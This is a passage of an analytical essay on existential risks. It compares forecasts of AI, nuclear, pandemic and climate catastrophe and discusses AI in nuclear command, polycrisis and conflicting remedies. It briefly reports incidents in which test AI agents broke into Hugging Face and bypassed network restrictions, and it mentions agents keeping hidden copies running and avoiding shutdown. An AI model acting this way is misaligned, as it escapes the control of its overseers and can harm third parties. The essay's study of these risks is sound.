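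The tournament can't settle by itself which of the four answers is right. Participants gave one probability for AI, so their forecasts don't show how much of the danger comes from misuse and how much from takeover. They forecast how much the planet would warm, but not how likely warming was to kill a tenth of humanity. They gave no forecasts for failure to use AI or for distraction, which aren't events.

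### Why the two sides didn't agree

After four months of discussion, with money offered for persuasive arguments, neither side had persuaded the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

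Superforecasters' doubts that very capable AI would arrive this century explain only part of the gap between their forecasts and those of AI experts. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, rising to 1% if AI that could replace human workers arrived by 2070. Under the same condition, the AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%, which was six times the superforecasters' estimate.

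Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether AI could kill everyone and whether it would have any reason to. According to Hadshar's summary of the teams' notes, some participants objected that the logistics would be extremely hard, people would defend themselves, and an AI would gain little from hunting down the millions who live in remote places. Others answered that an AI might improve itself until it had new means of killing people, and that it might need to succeed only once.

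The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. It reports that the worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and largely understood one another's arguments. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The best one they found would narrow a gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one point.

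Yet the two groups' forecasts for the next 1,000 years were close. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, or at least halve the population and make life much worse. Both groups gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics therefore gave a low figure for 2100 mainly because they expected the danger to come later, and much less because they were confident that people would solve the problem.

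One of the questions they found is relevant to the incidents of 2026. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body such as METR concluded that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They gave a 1% chance that a body would reach this conclusion by 2030. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep hidden copies running inside a company, which is close to such a conclusion. But hers is one researcher's prediction, and even a formal finding would have left the sceptics' estimate far below the worried group's.

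### How the forecasts have held up

Participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alexander reports that the institute went back to a few of them in May 2023 and most didn't want to change their answers. But on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI rose from 6% to 15% in about a year.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions (of 172) that had answers by mid-2025, but both badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

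| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, which seems to favour the experts' higher estimates of the risk. But they were further off on green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be taking 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year out of the air by 2024. Superforecasters expected 320,000, and the true figure was about 10,000. Perhaps the experts expected fast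 progress in every technology and happened to be closer on AI.

The institute also compared the accuracy of each participant's short-term forecasts so far with that person's estimates for 2100, and found almost no correlation for any danger. Short-term accuracy therefore doesn't help anyone choose between 0.38% and 3%.

Two very simple methods beat the individual forecasters. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other that the current trend would continue. They did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This makes it hard to use such scores to judge forecasts of catastrophe, because someone who always predicts no catastrophe will score very well until one happens. The groups' medians did much better than the average individual, which is a reason to prefer the medians to any one person's forecast.

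More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence existed, and experts gave a 9% chance.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. In the 2022 results, however, superforecasters gave 1.83% to a war that killed more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. The smaller disaster must be more likely than the larger one, and five extra years can't explain the difference. The two panels contained different people, but if superforecasters have a reliable method for such questions, their answers shouldn't conflict in this way.

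In the institute's 2025 forecasts about biological misuse, experts put the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, deliberately or by accident, at 0.3%. They raised it to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most didn't expect this before 2030, but tests suggested that a model had already done it. At 1.5% a year, the chance of such an epidemic in the three and a quarter years to the end of 2029 is nearly 5%. The experts also thought that safeguards on the models and controls on synthetic DNA would bring the yearly chance back down to about 0.4%. Such an epidemic could be more than 8,000 times smaller than a global catastrophe, so these forecasts support the claim that misuse could soon kill many people, but are weak evidence about the danger to civilisation.

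The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which its *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year project. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the survey of May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters thought a "major AI-driven harm event" more likely than not by 2050. Such an event could kill far fewer than 820 million people. The survey closed on 10 June, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it can't show whether the attack changed the forecasts.

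Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, far above the 1.1% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 for the whole period to 2050. Hubinger has seen four more years of progress, but he is one person, and individual estimates have always varied enormously. The middle 90% of the tournament's forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, according to a calculation in the discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* that leaves out seven participants.

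### Worry and probability

Many surveys that journalists cite as evidence about the danger from AI don't collect probability estimates. The World Economic Forum's list ranks risks by severity, and AI came 30th over two years and 5th over ten. Respondents placed economic conflict between countries first over two years, which may well be right for a government or company planning its next budget.

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%, and more than a third gave at least 10%. When a University College London survey asked AI researchers what worried them most, only 3% chose an existential threat, but researchers can take that threat seriously and still worry more about something else.

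The same opinions could produce both results. Imagine 100 researchers who each think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction this century and is certain to spread lies and put people out of work. They might all name the lies or the job losses as their greatest worry, and a newspaper could report that no researcher's main concern is extinction. If they were asked for the probability of extinction instead, they would all say 5%, which a newspaper could report as a warning from AI researchers that AI may wipe out humanity.

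This contrast also appears within the AI Impacts survey. More of its respondents (86%) were seriously concerned about false information, such as deepfakes, than about any other harm, even though they gave extinction a probability that would be unacceptable in air travel. How much people worry about a harm depends not only on how bad it would be, but also on how soon it will come, how sure they are of it and whether it is part of their own work. A critic who cites the 3% and a campaigner who cites the 5% may therefore both be quoting their survey correctly.

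Public polls have the same difficulty. The survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which AI came below war and climate change, measured importance, and someone could think AI is more likely to cause extinction but still care more about a war in the news. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked more directly about extinction, having 1,452 British adults write down the three things most likely to cause it in the next 100 years. The question didn't suggest any answers, but the lists don't show how likely people thought each cause was. Someone could give AI a 10% chance and leave it out because three other causes seemed likelier, or list it third and think the chance is one in a million.

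Polls that do ask the public for probabilities give odd answers. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, 478 people, mostly British and American graduates, put the chance of human extinction from nuclear weapons by 2030 at 1%, which is 1,000 times the superforecasters' figure. *Public opinion about existential risk* reports that in several studies Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017, the median estimate for extinction from any cause within 50 years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, but the mean ranged from 11% to 18%. The means were so much higher because more than one person in ten answered 50% or higher.

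### How much weight the numbers can bear

Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before. For a nuclear catastrophe the count is zero, and people in the tournament disagreed about whether to count Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Some treated them as one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years, while others excluded them because they came at the end of a world war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one team wrote that this choice can change the estimate by "an order of magnitude, or even more".

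Some forecasters used a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, we can be about 95% confident that its yearly chance is below 3/*n*, provided the chance stays the same. After 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, the limit is 3.9% a year, which would make one almost certain by 2100. The record is equally consistent with a chance of nearly zero. To choose an estimate between those limits, forecasters have to judge the risk of false alarms, how leaders would act and the effects of soot.

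AI lacks even that much history. Karger says that most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions where the true probability is between 20% and 80%, and that nobody knows how best to ask about very unlikely events. A weather forecaster who gives a 1% chance of snow can check that forecast over hundreds of days. But humanity's survival until 2100 would hardly show whether 0.38% or 3% was the better estimate.

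Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction in the form "one in so many", with examples of other rare events, their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for a percentage. People who answer in percentages seem to treat 1% as the lowest reasonable answer. In a discussion of the tournament's results, an employee of the institute said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be weaker among experts and superforecasters. That is plausible, since superforecasters regularly work with probabilities, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates by a factor of 1,000.

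AI Impacts asked one random group of researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Another group was asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second possibility is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. The mention of losing control probably gave people a story to imagine.

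The institute also made a mistake in reporting results from its newer panel. It asked members to predict which description of AI progress other members would later choose, but presented the answers as the probability that each description would come true. It corrected the report after readers objected.

The choice of respondents may also have affected the estimates. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have worried about AI for many years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end, and those who stayed may have found the subject more convincing than those who left. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, said he had met nobody in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. Selection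 could therefore have raised the experts' estimates or produced a group that knew less than the word "expert" implies. A survey of people at a summit on existential security has a similar problem, because people who think the subject is nonsense are unlikely to attend.

The reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' answers, are weak evidence of lower risk. The median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3% among the five AI experts with the best scores, compared with 12% among AI experts as a whole. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they already knew.

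Despite these faults, the forecasts still show how large an error would change the ranking. AI risk would match nuclear risk before 2030 if the superforecasters' estimate for AI were 50 times too low, or if the experts' were only about three times too low. Both groups have already underestimated AI's progress, and a threefold error is easy to believe. The experts' figures therefore give little support for ranking nuclear war clearly ahead this decade, while the superforecasters' figures would still put it ahead even if they contained quite a large error.

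The numbers also help determine whether a disagreement affects a particular decision. If advanced AI would halve the number of deaths, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.38 percentage points to break even. That is the superforecasters' entire estimate of the risk from AI by 2100, so on their view the delay would only break even if it removed all of the danger. On the AI experts' estimate of 3%, it would have to remove about an eighth. The two groups should therefore disagree about a general pause, but they need not disagree about stopping test agents from reaching the internet, which takes little effort and would be worth doing at either figure.

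## How the risks affect one another, and where remedies conflict

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave nuclear weapons and AI separate probabilities, but a nuclear war that started because an AI system misread a radar signal would count under both. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, endorses the view of a conference of Nobel laureates that nobody can understand or govern the two dangers in isolation.

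Suppose a war will happen only if a border crisis and a false alarm coincide. Preventing either would prevent the war, so each accounts for all of the deaths, and their shares add up to 200%. Someone listing the dangers by death toll can count those deaths only once, but someone choosing between remedies should credit each remedy with everything it would prevent, including harms listed under other dangers. It still makes sense to rank the dangers separately, as long as nobody adds up the figures or assumes that the best remedy must target the top-ranked danger.

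### AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace how AI already in use could make older dangers worse:

| Danger | How present-day AI could add to it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Rivalry over AI turns military, or better hacking exposes one side's secrets, and a government is tempted to strike first |
| Pandemics | False information on social media turns people against vaccines and quarantine, AI helps someone design a pathogen, or rival states develop biological weapons |
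| Climate change | False information prevents agreement on what to do, computers use more electricity, and oil companies use AI to find more oil |

An AI arms race could also use up money and attention that governments need for everything else.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw these links as arrows in a diagram. They tentatively conclude that AI's effect on relations between states deserves the most study, because tension between states worsens five of the six sources of risk they consider. But the diagram doesn't show how strong each link is, and one strong link could matter more than five weak ones. Their emissions figure shows why strength matters. They cite an estimate that training one language model released 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which is only about what 60 people emit in a year.

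The links through false information are also uncertain. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, worries about disinformation but accepts that such campaigns have probably had little effect on elections so far. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a good case that the links exist, but they deliberately leave out most of the ways AI could reduce these dangers, such as by detecting an outbreak early, so their case doesn't show whether AI raises the total risk.

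### AI in nuclear early warning and command

The link from AI to nuclear war is the easiest to trace. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and radars track objects in flight. Computers combine the signals, officers judge whether the attack is real, and a leader decides what to do. AI could help at every stage before the decision. The American general then in charge of nuclear forces talked about using AI to collect data automatically, process data faster and share it with allies, according to War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024).

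Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't remove the danger. War on the Rocks warns that AI could change how people make decisions, work faster than anyone can supervise, or introduce an error that spreads unnoticed from one system to the next.

A more accurate warning system could make war more likely if people trust it too much. Suppose, using invented figures, that on any given day there is a one in a million chance of a real attack and a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. About 99 in every 100 alarms will be false. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, about ten in every eleven alarms will still be false, but officers who have hardly ever seen the system make a mistake may believe it. The risk of an accidental war is roughly the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that a leader acts on one. If false alarms become ten times rarer but leaders become twenty times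 as likely to act on them, the risk doubles. Stanislav Petrov disbelieved his computer in 1983 partly because the satellite system was new and he didn't trust it.

AI could also have helped Petrov. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the satellite warning, and a better system might have recognised the reflection. Faster processing could give a president several more minutes to think, but its effect on the risk of war depends heavily on whether governments use that time to check the warning or to fire sooner.

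Hacking could start a war in another way. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a case in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, and the targeted government has minutes to decide whether anyone ordered it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on such networks. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face makes it plausible that a military AI agent could exceed its instructions, but the victim probably wouldn't believe that explanation.

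#### What governments have promised

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's former national security adviser, Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this the first substantive joint statement by the two leaders on AI's risks to national security. But RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that it covers only the decision itself. Both countries have been exploring AI for other parts of their nuclear command systems, and a president could order a strike because of a faulty AI analysis without breaking the commitment.

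The United States, Britain and France had promised more in 2022. They committed to human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" should include analysing warnings. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by all nine nuclear states except Israel and North Korea, but their positions differ. China wants people to take "ultimate responsibility", while Russia objects to using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't define it. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits, and no active talks about how to put human control into practice.

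Broader talks followed in September, when Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on "superintelligence" and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that nobody will enforce or verify these commitments, and compares them to the voluntary measures that Washington and Moscow used in the Cold War to avoid misunderstandings. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They gave no time frame for their promised dialogue on nuclear risks, according to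 Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Governments can easily make such promises, because none of them wants a machine to start a war and outsiders can hardly check whether they keep their word. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not the software in a command bunker. *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, from the Russian news site Pravda.Ru, reports that no nuclear state supported a December 2025 United Nations resolution calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems.

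War on the Rocks proposes setting a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch, based on how regulators treat nuclear power stations, instead of relying on promises about humans. The limit would cover launches caused by bad advice as well as automatic ones. However, engineers have decades of records on pumps and valves, while there are none on how presidents behave when an AI system warns them of incoming missiles. The calculated probability would therefore be mostly guesswork, though working it out might still uncover faults.

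Nobody knows how much AI changes the chance of nuclear war, but even a change too small for any test to detect can matter. For example, if AI added one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a war that would kill 5.7 billion people, expected deaths would rise by 57,000 a year.

### Polycrisis

Suppose a city's hospitals have 100 spare beds. The city could cope with a cyberattack that closes 60 of them, or with an epidemic that brings in 70 patients who need a bed, but if both happen in the same week, 30 people go without.

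Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that AI could do something similar to civilisation as a whole. He calls this a polycrisis, and his argument has three claims. The first is that AI will cause several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and easier access to weapons. The second is that these harms will together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. The third is that the combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

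Bales starts from a world where no single country or company dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI system pursues a goal without limit. So, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he doesn't need to start with a superintelligence.

He thinks the harms would make one another worse by weakening a society's ability to respond to anything. Job losses and inequality could cause unrest. Repeated attacks could exhaust the people who deal with them, as COVID-19 exhausted British hospital staff. Rich people with private doctors and guards might not notice how bad things had become, and everyone else might be unable to agree on what was true.

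Bales describes three ways this could end in an existential catastrophe. A small group could gain lasting power, people could hand over most decisions to AI because their competitors had done so, or a power-seeking AI could defeat a society too disorganised to resist. These are much the same as the coup, gradual disempowerment and takeover that other writers fear, so his argument gives a reason to think those catastrophes more likely but doesn't add a new one. He mentions pandemics and nuclear war only in a footnote, although a weakened society would probably be in more danger from them this decade.

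Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately leaves out AI's benefits. Doubts about his three claims compound, as they do in the takeover argument. If each claim has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 12.5%, and that is only if his assumptions about the world hold.

The claim that the harms make one another worse is the hardest to assess, because harm can also provoke a response that prevents more harm. Bales admits that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation. Something like this happened in 2026, when the break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to isolate its test systems. Responding so well to ten such incidents in a month, during an epidemic, would be much harder.

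Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey also expected risks to spread, with economic conflict between countries contributing to broken supply chains, shortages and armed conflict. The survey recorded their opinions and did not measure these effects. If risks do combine in this way, spare capacity is more valuable than a ranking of separate hazards suggests, because hospitals can use the same empty beds in whichever disaster occurs.

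### Remedies that help against several dangers

Screening DNA orders is one remedy that doesn't depend on who is right about AI. A company that makes synthetic DNA compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. This can stop a novice with a chatbot, a trained terrorist, or a misaligned AI that has to order its materials, and it hardly slows legitimate research. But screening needs constant updating. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. They worked with the suppliers on a fix, which caught most but not all of the redesigned versions.

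Cyber defence is useful against criminals, hostile governments and AI agents that leave their test environment. It also protects hospitals during an epidemic and nuclear command networks during a crisis.

Testing by outsiders could reduce misuse and the risk of takeover. It might also reduce failure to use AI, since a hospital, for example, is more likely to buy a system that outsiders have checked. But the tests can be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and so were the ones that AISI allowed onto the internet. More testing is a good idea only if the testers can contain the systems.

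Hotlines between governments could help with false alarms, cyberattacks and AI incidents. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) describes an almost complete lack of communication between nuclear adversaries about strategic stability in 2025. But a government can only warn others about incidents it has noticed, and the other side may not answer. China's defence minister, for example, declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

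### Remedies that conflict

Other remedies reduce one danger but increase another. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) lets a clinic with a poor internet connection run the model on its own computer, and lets outsiders study it. Publishing also makes it harder for a few companies or rulers to keep the best AI for themselves. But once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't correct or recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. This conflict is slight for a model that predicts floods but severe for one that can help make weapons, so it makes little sense to support or oppose open release in general.

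Pursuing AI's benefits conflicts with climate targets because data centres' emissions grow with their use of electricity. Limiting the largest data centres would slow general-purpose AI but hardly affect narrow tools such as flood and storm models. People who fear an AI takeover would see that slowdown as an advantage.

#### The pauses of 2026

People who want to slow AI down and people who want to use it sooner disagree most directly about pauses. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work after the incidents with rogue agents:

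| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and its riskier training exercises | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | From late September, until it is confident in new safeguards |

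OpenAI gave the August dates in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported the September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Customers kept the models they already had, and companies kept introducing new ones. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

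Nobody appears to have identified a patient, flood warning or scientific project that was harmed by the pauses. This is unsurprising for such short pauses, but it is weak evidence that they did no harm, because people harmed by a delay are hard to identify. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of all deaths, and the August pause delayed it by two weeks, the pause would eventually lead to about 24,000 preventable deaths. The actual delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI's staff could do other work during the pause and its competitors kept going.

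For the same reason, the pauses may have achieved little. An agent got around OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September, about three weeks after the company restarted its largest run, so the August pauses hadn't solved the underlying problem. And when a company pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead.

Amodei tried to address this in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", also called for slower development.

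The other two steps depend on people who may not want to take them. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. The Straits Times reports that when Trump agreed to the alert channel with China, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. If Bessent's exchange of testing methods with China goes ahead, it will be a small part of the international cooperation that Amodei asked for. It could make testing safer, but neither country has agreed to slow down.

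### Speeding up protection

Slowing all technology down is a crude remedy, because it delays vaccines along with weapons. In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar proposal with more emphasis on defence and on spreading power widely.

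On this view, the order in which inventions arrive matters more than their dates. If a vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses arrives in 2030 and the ability to design new ones arrives in 2032, people have two years to vaccinate. If they arrive in the opposite order, an attacker has two years to use new viruses before the vaccine exists. Delaying both inventions by ten years would not change their order or the gap between them, so a general pause helps only if researchers use the time to get protection ready first.

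The two kinds of technology are hard to tell apart. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company described changing one setting in their safety software so that it sought out toxic molecules instead of rejecting them. Within six hours it had suggested 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of them.

Safety research can also speed up the development of the AI systems it is meant to control. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems from human judgements, partly because they worried about systems pursuing the wrong goals. The method later helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use, which brought in money for larger models.

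Even a system that looks purely defensive can frighten a rival. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts America's planned missile shield, Golden Dome, among the signs of a new arms race. A shield that could stop a few dozen missiles might not stop a full Russian attack, but it might stop the missiles Russia had left after an American first strike, so Russia has a reason to build more.

A rough test of whether a technology is safe to speed up is whether an attacker would want it too. Attackers have little use for better ventilation in schools, early detection of disease in sewage, or more comfortable masks, so those pass. Mirror bacteria are an equally clear case for slowing down. A model that finds flaws in software fails the test, because both attackers and defenders want it. OpenAI's plan to give defenders Astra's most advanced functions first could work as long as nobody else releases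 an equally capable model without limits.

### Where more money would help

Published figures for spending on these dangers measure different things. 80,000 Hours estimated that people spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. The total must be much higher now, since in 2023 the British government put £100 million into the group that became AISI. AI companies also pay for safety work, but that spending is hard to separate from what they spend on making products reliable.

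The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparing properly for pandemics would cost $31.1 billion a year, and that international funding was $10.5 billion a year short. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Toby Ord's finding that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had a budget of $1.4 million a year, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

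Governments spend more than foundations on reducing nuclear risk. They pay over €400 million a year for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their nuclear weapons in 2024, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons.

An extra dollar usually does more good in a field with little funding, because the best projects tend to get money first. Suppose each doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good. An extra dollar then does half as much good in a field whose budget is twice as large. If foundations give $50 million a year to nuclear work and $5 billion to climate work, roughly the present gap, an extra dollar for climate would do more good only if doubling the climate money would achieve over 100 times as much as doubling the nuclear money. Someone could believe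 that, but it is a much stronger claim than saying climate change is the larger problem.

This reasoning fails if there is little worth funding. A foundation can pay for research on arms control, but it can't make two presidents sign a treaty. The MacArthur Foundation left the nuclear field partly because an outside evaluation found that it was unlikely to reach its goal. A small field may also have too few trained people to use a sudden increase in funding well. And a danger may attract little money because it is small or because a few people can deal with it cheaply, as is probably true of mirror bacteria.

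Total spending also includes money that makes a danger worse. A government that pays for both better early warning and missiles that must be fired within minutes may be less safe than one that buys neither.
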